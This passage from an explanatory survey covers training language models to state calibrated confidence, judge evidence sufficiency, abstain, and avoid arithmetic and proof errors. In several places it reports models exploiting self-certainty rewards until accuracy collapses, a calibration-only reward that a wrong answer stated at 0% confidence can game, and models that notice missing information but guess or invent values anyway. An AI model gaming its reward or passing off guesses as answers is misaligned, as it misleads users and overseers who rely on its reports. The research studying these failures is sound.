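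They conclude that certainty rewards work best if the model starts with high token entropy and is already strong in the subject. To test the role of starting entropy, they blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or below gained little or nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a large amount of mathematical text, was still improving after 80 steps.

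### When certainty rises and accuracy collapses

Even that model's gains may not last. Lu, Yang and colleagues later ran Intuitor on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026). All three improved at first and then declined. Between steps 30 and 80, Qwen3-1.7B's self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while its accuracy on MATH fell from 73.43% to zero. Llama's accuracy also fell to zero as its self-certainty rose.

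Some of the failures behind the zero accuracy may have been unfinished responses rather than wrong conclusions. In one example, a late version of a model trained with Intuitor was looking for the divisors of 284. It calculated that 284 ÷ 2 = 142 but left 142 out of its list, then checked the incomplete list repeatedly. This response was 3,641 tokens long, while the accuracy tests allowed only 3,072. The decline varied between experiments. In another comparison in the same paper, accuracy with Intuitor fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

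Lu and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show why accuracy can rise before it collapses. A response takes one of three forms: a common wrong one with low certainty (starting probability 0.80), a right one with medium certainty (0.19), or a rare wrong one with high certainty (0.01). Training on certainty multiplies these probabilities by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), respectively, where θ grows as training continues, then rescales them to sum to one.

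| θ | Common wrong response | Right response | Rare wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

At first, the right response becomes more frequent, mainly by replacing the common mistake. Later, the rare mistake overtakes both because it has the highest certainty. The reward stays the same throughout, so doing well on a test early in training doesn't mean that further training is safe.

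Lu and colleagues still see certainty as useful, provided that it is high across most of a response and not just on average. A response can have a high average because it contains a long, predictable passage, even if the model was unsure at an important step. Their method, selective internal feedback (SIF), has four steps:

1. **Sort the tokens.** SIF ranks the tokens in each response by self-certainty and averages the scores in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread from the most certain to the least certain.
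2. **Compare responses.** One response beats another to the same question if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. **Assign the reward.** A response earns 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if it does not.
4. **Leave out weak comparisons.** SIF ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens and groups in which every remaining response has the same reward.

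After training with SIF, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3% on twelve tests, up from 39.2%. The best checkpoint from Intuitor reached 43.5%, and GRPO with an answer key reached 43.8%. But the responses SIF kept were correct only slightly more often than the full batch, 73.3% compared with 71.1% at the end of training. SIF measures only certainty, so it can still keep a wrong response if the model is highly certain throughout.

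The same concern applies to other rewards that a model generates for itself. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey such methods in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* and warn that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Where an answer key exists, training can reward confidence for matching accuracy instead of for being high. This requires a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best expected score when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score is an example. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q, the expected penalty is

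p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q² = (q − p)² + p · (1 − p)

The model's choice of q affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p. If p is 0.6, stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence, because with the same p, stating 60% would give an expected penalty of 0.48 and stating 100% only 0.40.

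A reward for calibration alone has a loophole: a model can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), closes it by also rewarding correctness:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, p, the expected reward is p², so a better chance of being right always raises the expected reward. This guarantee also holds for other proper scoring rules if they are suitably bounded, but not for the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no limit. Under the logarithmic score, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would get 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

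*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the target is the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, and the target is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If a model solves the tablet problem in three attempts out of ten, its first target is 30% every time. Its second target is 100% after the correct answer, "Thursday at 8 a.m.", and 0% after "Thursday at 4 p.m."

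Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on other subjects. The table gives the expected calibration error followed by the AUROC for the 30B model, using confidence stated after the answer.

| Test | Reward for accuracy only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (BigMathDigits) | 0.162 / 0.53 | 0.029 / 0.81 | 0.022 / 0.80 |
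| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.400 / 0.50 | 0.130 / 0.62 | 0.025 / 0.73 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.418 / 0.51 | 0.144 / 0.81 | 0.111 / 0.86 |
| Difficult short facts (SimpleQA) | 0.942 / 0.51 | 0.437 / 0.67 | 0.399 / 0.67 |

Both calibration methods transferred only partly to new subjects. On SimpleQA, the model trained with CALIBER was right about 5% of the time, and its calibration error was still 40 percentage points. RLCR lowered accuracy on GPQA to 42.8%, compared with 59.9% for the accuracy-only reward and 58.0% for CALIBER.

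Better calibration did not always help identify errors. On GPQA, CALIBER reduced the 7B model's calibration error from 0.419 before training to 0.093, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585. The model had learned to state lower confidence without getting better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Outside mathematics, its confidence rose by an average of only five points between the two estimates when its answer was right, and fell by less than four when it was wrong.

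Part of the difficulty may be that models write confidence as text. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that stated figures cluster on a few values, so right and wrong answers often share the same one. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and calculates confidence from their probabilities:

c = p(H) ÷ (p(H) + p(L))

This confidence figure can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly to reduce its squared error against a target. The target is halfway between the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group. If three of eight attempts succeed, the target is about 0.69 for a right answer and 0.19 for a wrong one. Including the group's share steadies training but pulls confidence towards the average for the question. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts with surprising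 outcomes, such as confident mistakes, when it trains the answers themselves.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or code and tested it on both. RLCR's calibration error on code was 0.075 after training on code but 0.228 after training on mathematics. For models trained on code and tested on mathematics, the error was 0.335 with ordinary GRPO, 0.170 with RLCR and 0.117 with CREDO.

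To test how useful these scores are in practice, the researchers kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence. With CREDO, 98.6% of those mathematics answers and 88.5% of those code answers were right, compared with 92.7% and 79.7% for ordinary GRPO. Even with CREDO, 11.5% of the high-confidence code answers were wrong.

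## Judging whether there is enough information to answer

Even a model that states its confidence honestly may receive a question and documents that don't contain enough evidence to settle the answer. Evidence sufficiency refers to whether they contain enough. It differs from information sufficiency, the state of low uncertainty described earlier, because a model can be almost certain of an answer that the question and documents don't support.

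Suppose the tablet question omits the interval: a patient takes the first of ten tablets at 8 a.m. on Monday, so when will they take the last? The question comes with a pharmacy leaflet, which may or may not include the line "one tablet every eight hours". Either way, the patient takes a tablet every eight hours, so the right answer is Thursday at 8 a.m.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
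| **The leaflet gives the interval** | The model counts nine gaps and answers Thursday at 8 a.m. | The model multiplies ten by eight and answers Thursday at 4 p.m. |
| **The leaflet omits the interval** | The model assumes eight hours and answers Thursday at 8 a.m. | The model assumes twelve hours and answers Friday at 8 p.m. |

A model can correctly judge that it has enough information and still give the wrong answer, "Thursday at 4 p.m." To make that judgement, it only has to check that the starting time, the number of tablets and the interval are all given, but to answer, it must also combine them correctly. If the interval is missing, the model should usually ask for it or abstain (decline to answer). A model that assumes an interval of eight hours may be right, but nobody could confirm its answer from the leaflet.

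### Sufficient context

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the question. If the answer is wrong, the fault may lie with the passages or with the model. To separate the two, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient.

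The definition does not refer to the correct answer, so it can be applied to new questions. But a passage with a false answer can also count as sufficient. If the leaflet misprinted the interval as six hours, a careful model would have sufficient context for the wrong answer, Wednesday at 2 p.m.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the context matched 81%.

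They then used Gemini's labels to sort models' answers on three test sets. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue include questions that require facts from several passages. With sufficient context, the models were right more often, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Some answers were marked wrong because the passages contradicted the answer key. In other cases, the model had the necessary facts but did not combine them correctly.

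When Gemini labeled the context insufficient, the leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases. Often they already knew the answer or could fill in a missing fact from memory. They also guessed some yes-or-no questions correctly, and some of Gemini's labels were wrong.

Adding passages made the models less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without them but on only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Much of this fall is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added context may raise a model's confidence.

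If the model abstained whenever the context was insufficient, it would withhold many right answers. To decide which questions to answer, the researchers instead combined the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate that its answer was right into a single score. On HotpotQA, using this score improved Gemma 27B's accuracy by more than 10% when it answered only the questions with the best scores. On MuSiQue, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time, adding the sufficiency label did not improve accuracy.

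### Asking what is missing

A simple verdict of "sufficient" or "insufficient" doesn't show what the model thinks is missing. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, ask for the gap first and then check whether it is real. Their Identify-then-Verify method has three steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads the question and the text five times, with some randomness, and describes any missing information each time.
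2. The software compares the meanings of the descriptions, much as PUMA compares reasoning steps, and keeps the one that is most similar, on average, to the others.
3. GPT-4o looks for the supposedly missing information in the text. If it finds it, the method labels the text sufficient. Otherwise, the label is insufficient.

The repeated attempts matter because the judgement can change from one run to the next. One question was how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. According to the text, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. This was judged sufficient in one run, but another run produced the objection that the figure might include other income.

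The last step checks only the gap chosen in the second step, so it can miss others. If the model's output listed the tablet interval as missing, but GPT-4o then found it in the leaflet, the method would label the leaflet sufficient even if another necessary fact was missing.

Jain and Garimella compared their method with two prompt-only methods. One prompted GPT-4o for a direct verdict, and the other, MIGRES, prompted a model to answer the question or call it unanswerable. To reduce the influence of memory, Jain and Garimella first removed the questions that GPT-4o could answer without the text, which made up more than two thirds of HotpotQA. The table shows how often each method judged sufficiency correctly.

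| Test | Direct verdict | MIGRES | Identify-then-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| MuSiQue (full) | 59.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| BBC | 63.9% | 66.9% | 78.8% |
| Reddit | 59.5% | 58.2% | 69.7% |
| SQuAD v2 | 82.9% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 69.0% | 57.6% |

The method helped most with questions that required inference, such as those in the BBC and Reddit sets. It did badly on SQuAD v2 and FaithEval, which require the text to contain the answer explicitly. One FaithEval question is about who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria. The passage lists the companies and public bodies that run the trains, and the method inferred that they also own the lines. A sentence stating that the government owns the lines had been removed for the test, so this reasonable-looking inference could have led to a wrong answer.

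When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to accept only explicit statements, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD v2 and 90.2% on FaithEval. The FaithEval result is weak evidence of better judgement because every passage in this part of the test lacks the answer, so a program that always returned "insufficient" would score 100%. A stricter rule would presumably also reject some sound inferences on the other tests.

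### Sufficiency as a success rate

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, define sufficiency by how often a particular model succeeds. They call a question together with a given selection of evidence an evidence state, x. The sufficiency of that state is

p\*(x) = P(the model's answer is right | x)

They estimate this probability by sampling ten answers. If a model solves the tablet problem in nine of ten samples with the interval and in one of ten without it, the two states have estimated sufficiencies of 0.9 and 0.1.

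Their training method, SuffiCE, teaches a model to predict this success rate before it answers. A prompt gives the model two choices, A to answer now and S to seek more information. The model's confidence is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and S. CREDO uses the same calculation with its tokens H and L.

Training brings this confidence closer to the measured success rate. CALIBER also trains a model to predict its success rate before reasoning, but SuffiCE does this for several selections of evidence on the same question, so its model has to learn how each piece of evidence changes its chances of success.

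Ordinary calibration doesn't require this. A model that gave 50% confidence both with and without the tablet interval would be perfectly calibrated over the two cases combined, since its average success rate is 50%, but its confidence would be off by 40 percentage points in each. Li and colleagues prove that the average squared error always splits into the error in the average confidence for each question, which is zero here, and the error in how confidence varies with the evidence, which is 0.16.

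The researchers tested SuffiCE on diagnoses from real emergency admissions (MIMIC), medical examination questions (MedQA) and MuSiQue. The table shows the two largest models' Brier scores, each followed by the AUROC. The Brier score here compares confidence with the success rate over ten answers, not with the result of a single answer.

| Model and test | Before training | After SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|
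| Kimi K2.6, MIMIC | 0.219 / 0.69 | 0.105 / 0.84 |
| Kimi K2.6, MedQA | 0.223 / 0.71 | 0.141 / 0.80 |
| Kimi K2.6, MuSiQue | 0.184 / 0.75 | 0.134 / 0.79 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MIMIC | 0.127 / 0.79 | 0.080 / 0.86 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MedQA | 0.143 / 0.74 | 0.091 / 0.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MuSiQue | 0.182 / 0.74 | 0.092 / 0.83 |

Before training, confidence tended to follow the amount of evidence more than its usefulness. Some MuSiQue questions require a chain of three paragraphs, each needed to make use of the next. With only the first two paragraphs, average confidence was 0.71, but only 6% of answers were right. SuffiCE reduced this average to 0.16.

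The same problem appears in Qwen3.5-9B's diagnosis of a case from MedQA. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and has not passed his first stool. An X-ray suggests a bowel obstruction, but only a biopsy can confirm that the cause is Hirschsprung disease.

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
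| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

After training, the model was more confident when given the decisive biopsy than when given the suggestive X-ray, but it was still much too confident when given only the history. Li and colleagues chose the evidence in advance, so they did not test whether a model using SuffiCE would request the biopsy.

### Sufficient for whom?

Defining sufficiency by success is useful in practice because it takes account of what the model remembers, allows for degrees and predicts whether answering now is likely to work. It also exposes misleading evidence. A leaflet with the wrong interval can satisfy Joren and colleagues' definition, but a model that relies on it will have a low success rate.

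However, a success rate does not separate missing evidence from poor reasoning. A model that always multiplies ten tablets by eight hours has a success rate of zero even with a complete leaflet. After SuffiCE training, it might learn to ask for more information, but no further document would correct its arithmetic. A model that always assumes an eight-hour interval would succeed every time without the leaflet, so its evidence would count as sufficient even though its answer rests on an unsupported assumption.

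Guessing can also raise the success rate. MIMIC offers four possible diagnoses, so a model choosing at random would be right 25% of the time. Training requires known answers, and the resulting labels apply only to the model that produced the sampled answers. A judgement based on the text is easier for a person to check and can be used with any model.

However, one model can predict another's success rates. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on Kimi K2.6's success rates, Qwen predicted them at least as accurately as Kimi did after its own SuffiCE training, as measured by Brier score on all three tests. A 4B model did much worse.

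Using both definitions would help locate the fault. If the text is sufficient but the success rate is low, the model's reasoning needs improvement. If the text is insufficient but the success rate is high, the answer probably comes from memory or a lucky assumption, and a user who needs a supported answer should look for a source.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model may also detect that information is missing and then carry on. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Half the test came from QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are school mathematics problems with one necessary value removed. The other half came from AbstentionBench, which also includes questions with false premises or no known answer.

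The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. Even so, every model did worse at abstaining than at answering, and worse at abstaining than people did in a separate study with 83 participants. But the models' ordinary instruction-tuned versions did better overall at abstaining than at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to training for reasoning.

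On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of their traces. But they often kept reasoning, and sometimes made up a typical value for the missing number.

To discourage this, the researchers developed a reward called SURE:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5 · (n − k) ÷ n

Here a is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model notices the missing tablet interval in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after sentence 40, its reward is 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 12, its reward is about 0.92.

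The researchers trained three 4B models and one 8B model with SURE. Correct abstentions rose by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points. The average trace for an unanswerable question shrank from 1,261 to 591 tokens.

Rewarding only correct answers and abstentions also improved abstention and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by just two points, but it left the reasoning traces almost as long as before. SURE's extra term therefore seems mainly to shorten the reasoning. The same Qwen3 model judged responses both during training and in the final tests, so the trained models may have learned to suit that judge.

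### How often leading models guess

For questions of fact, the evidence may be entirely in the model's memory. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests whether models recall facts correctly and abstain when they can't. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company, which tests AI models, reports a "hallucination rate" that measures how often a model guesses when it does not answer correctly:

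guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The guessing rate excludes correct answers from its denominator. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong, gives 5 partial answers and declines 15, its guessing rate is 20 ÷ 40 = 50%, although it got only 20% of the questions wrong.

These are the rates for several leading models in autumn 2026:

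| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figures are all from Artificial Analysis. The GPT figures are from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the Claude figure is from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the Gemini figures are from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "High" was the highest setting available for Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

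Each rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so each model is scored on a different set of questions. A low rate also doesn't imply much knowledge. On an earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If this is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description suggests, the scores and guessing rates imply that Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of questions correctly and 17% wrongly, compared with about 59% and 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude would have given more right answers than Gemini, but also more than three times as many wrong ones.

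Guessing rates can change quickly between models from the same developer. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, and found that the lower rate did not come with lower accuracy.

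## Arithmetic and formal logic

In arithmetic and formal logic, a question can contain everything needed to answer it, and a short program can check the result exactly. Missing evidence and disputed facts can't explain a wrong answer to such a question, so the model must have made a mistake in working it out. The model's confidence may or may not reflect that mistake.

### One wrong carry

Suppose a model works out 487 × 236 by long multiplication, starting with 487 × 6. Seven sixes are 42, so it writes 2 and carries 4. Eight sixes are 48, and adding 4 makes 52, so it should write 2 and carry 5, but it carries 4. Four sixes are 24, and adding 4 makes 28, so the first partial product comes out as 2,822.

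| Line | Correct | With the wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 487 × 6 | 2,922 | 2,822 |
| 487 × 30 | 14,610 | 14,610 |
| 487 × 200 | 97,400 | 97,400 |
| Sum | 114,932 | 114,832 |

Every step after the wrong carry is correct given the steps before it. The sum of 24 and 4 is 28, the other two partial products are right, and the three numbers in the last column add up to 114,832. The answer also looks plausible, with the right number of digits, the right last two digits and an error of less than 0.1%. Once the model has written 2,822, adding correctly produces the wrong total, so the model can give each remaining digit a probability close to 1.

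Small models make mistakes much like this one. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four, with no written reasoning. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. Of its wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, which suggests a faulty carry.

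When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Bolton and colleagues infer that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its value. The effect was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models.

How a number is split into tokens also affects accuracy. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small network to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The network reached 89% accuracy with spaces between the digits and 1% without them. Most of the remaining errors were in two of the middle digits, and the wrong digits were almost always off by one.

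### How step errors add up

Suppose a solution has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability p, the errors are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier one. Then

P(every step is right) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step in a 100-step solution independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model could therefore be 99% confident in each step, with perfect calibration, and still reach a wrong answer almost two times in three.

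Real errors only partly fit these assumptions. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on addition with leading 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were asked to add pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Without a calculator, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. It still made occasional mistakes by not using the tool or by miscopying its output.

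Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5:

- **Close carries.** The digits in a column add up to 9 and the model carries a 1 anyway, or they add up to 10 and it doesn't.
- **Misalignment.** The model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by one or more places.

The formula works fairly well for close carries. Bie and colleagues selected additions with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model handled correctly before its first carrying error. For several models, the counts were close to what independent errors would produce, although some models were less likely to make an error on the last close carry. Only about a fifth of columns involve a close carry, so an addition of two 100-digit numbers has about 20 risky steps instead of 100. With a 1% risk of error at each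 step, the formula gives an 82% chance of avoiding errors, compared with 37% for 100 steps.

Digit misalignment does not fit the formula, because one alignment error can make the whole answer wrong. Misalignment also depends on the form of the problem. GPT-5 processes long numbers in groups of three digits, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

The number of carries can also be a poor guide to difficulty. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared versions of a model from three stages of training. The versions scored between 96.8% and 100% on problems in which a carry runs through every digit, but between 65.6% and 73.8% on problems whose digits suggest a long run of carries without producing one.

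### The right digit inside a wrong answer

One explanation for close-carry errors is that models hold the carry as an approximate quantity instead of a whole number. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. For each column they define a carry potential

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

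The researchers propose that the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds down. The noise has little effect when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 0.99, a small overestimate turns a carry of 0 into a carry of 1. Qwen3-4B's addition errors did cluster near whole-number values of Φ. The same account may explain the close-carry errors of larger models, since a column total of 9 puts Φ just below 1 and a total of 10 puts it at 1 or slightly above. But when Bolton and colleagues applied the account to Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit multiplications, it fitted the error rates worse than a flat line.

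Wen and colleagues also found that probes could read both the right digit and the one the model was about to write from the same internal state. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan had reported a similar result for Gemma 2 2B on three-digit additions in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). On a test set where half of the model's answers were wrong, their probes identified the first digit of the right answer more than 90% of the time.

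A probe might predict the correct sum by reading the two numbers in the question and adding them itself. To test this, the researchers looked at an early layer, where probes could read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly but could not yet predict the sum. They conclude that the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct sum, which the model doesn't fully use when it writes its answer.

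Probes that predicted whether the model's first digit was right also reached over 90% accuracy, and over 80% on addition steps in written solutions to word problems. Correcting the errors was much harder. When Sun and colleagues had the model redo the steps that a probe flagged, it fixed at most 11% of the wrong ones, though it made none of the right ones wrong. Training a model on examples of mistakes may not help either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted artificial errors, including wrong carries, into four-digit multiplications used for training, and the models did not learn to correct their own errors.

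### Valid, sound and faithfully translated

An addition has one right result. A logical argument can be valid but unsound, as in this syllogism:

- All mammals live on land.
- All whales are mammals.
- Therefore, all whales live on land.

In symbols, with M for mammals, L for things that live on land and W for whales, it becomes

∀x (M(x) → L(x)), ∀x (W(x) → M(x)), therefore ∀x (W(x) → L(x))

A proof checker would accept this argument because the conclusion follows from the premises. But the first premise and the conclusion are both false.

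A model can also make a mistake when translating an argument into symbols. "Only members may vote, and Ana is a member, so Ana may vote" is invalid, since members may have to meet other conditions. The correct translation of the rule is V(x) → M(x), which means that anyone who may vote is a member. If a model instead writes M(x) → V(x), which means that every member may vote, the symbolic argument becomes valid. A proof checker would accept it because the checker receives only the symbols and can't compare them with the English.

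### Proofs that a program can check

The cleanest test of logical reasoning removes both complications by using symbols that have no set meaning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) does this with ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write proofs, look for errors in proofs, restore hidden parts and fill gaps. The notation is simple enough to explain in a short prompt. A program checks the results, ignoring small formatting mistakes and identifying the first real error.

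The researchers tested 24 models released between late 2024 and early 2026. The table shows how three of the strongest did on some of the tasks.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a proof | 96% | 84% | 93% |
| Check a proof (flawed proofs only) | 88% | 64% | 75% |
| Name the equations that justify every step | 79% | 94% | 70% |
| Fill a gap in a proof made of equations | 82% | 61% | 41% |
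| Write a proof from three axiom patterns and one rule | 71% | 39% | 14% |

The figures in the top row are less impressive than they look, because only 53 of the 300 proofs contained an error. A program that approved every proof would score 82%. On the flawed proofs, a model had to reject the proof and also find the faulty step.

Progress on the easier tasks has been fast. When the researchers began in late 2024, they worried that even the basic proof-writing task might be too hard, but Gemini 2.5 Pro later scored 94% on it. The models in the table are several releases behind the leading models of late 2026.

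The equation-naming task can also be used to test the compounding formula. Its 200 proofs have 3,904 steps in total, or about 19.5 each. The middle column below shows how many whole proofs each model would get right if its errors were independent.

| Model | Steps right | Whole proofs right, if errors were independent | Whole proofs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 67% | 79% |
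| o3 | 96% | 45% | 67% |

All three models did better than the formula predicts, by more than rounding or differences in proof length can explain. Their errors must therefore cluster in certain proofs, which leaves more of the other proofs free of errors. For example, if 100 solutions have 100 steps each and 1% of all the steps are wrong, all 100 errors could fall in one solution and leave the other 99 correct. Some of the clustering may come from models leaving out part of a proof, since the test counts missing steps as wrong. The steps in this task don't build on the model's earlier answers, so a mistake cannot spread as a wrong carry does.

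Models make errors in their own proofs that they easily recognise elsewhere. In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from the statement "A16 or A15", an elementary mistake because A16 alone could be true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested nine leading models and collected one such error from each proof that contained any. Out of 300 proofs per model, this gave 58 errors from GPT-5.2, 61 from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 91 from Claude Opus 4.5. They then showed each model its own faulty steps in isolation and asked whether the conclusion followed.

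Every model rejected all of its own errors and rated them as easy to spot. The models also gave suitable counterexamples, which suggests they weren't simply rejecting everything. As with Gemma's additions, the models could get the step right but didn't do so while producing the answer. Rechecking every step would also lead models to reject some good reasoning, however. GPT-5.2 found fault with 12% of the correct proofs in the checking task.

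### Confidence in a finished proof

In the gap-filling task, models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings into probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. No model was well calibrated overall. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, each with an expected calibration error of 0.12, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.13. The error was above 0.2 for every other model and above 0.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

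Most models were furthest off at the two highest ratings, where a user would most want to rely on them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were exceptions. At the top rating, GPT-5.2's accuracy was within one percentage point of the assigned 95%, and Claude Opus 4.5's differed by five points, but GPT-5.2 was off by 50 points at another rating. Part of the error may come from converting ratings to probabilities, since the researchers chose the probabilities and the models chose only a rating.

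Some models also gave up on gaps and labeled them impossible to fill. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each gave this label to more than 150 of the 200 gaps, although only seven were impossible. Their explanations often mentioned the complexity of the problem, yet their median confidence was 4 out of 5.

### Meeting every condition and still being wrong

A proof checker can confirm that an answer meets the stated conditions, but this shows the answer is correct only if the conditions allow only one answer. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, make this distinction precise for problems in which a model is given part of a mathematical structure and has to supply the rest. They call a completion internally correct if it satisfies all the given constraints, and predictively correct if it also matches the true structure, except possibly in the names of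 its elements.

One of their examples translates into a puzzle about seats. In a group of at most four people, each person either stays put or swaps seats with one other person. Mia stays put, and at least one pair swaps. How many people are there?

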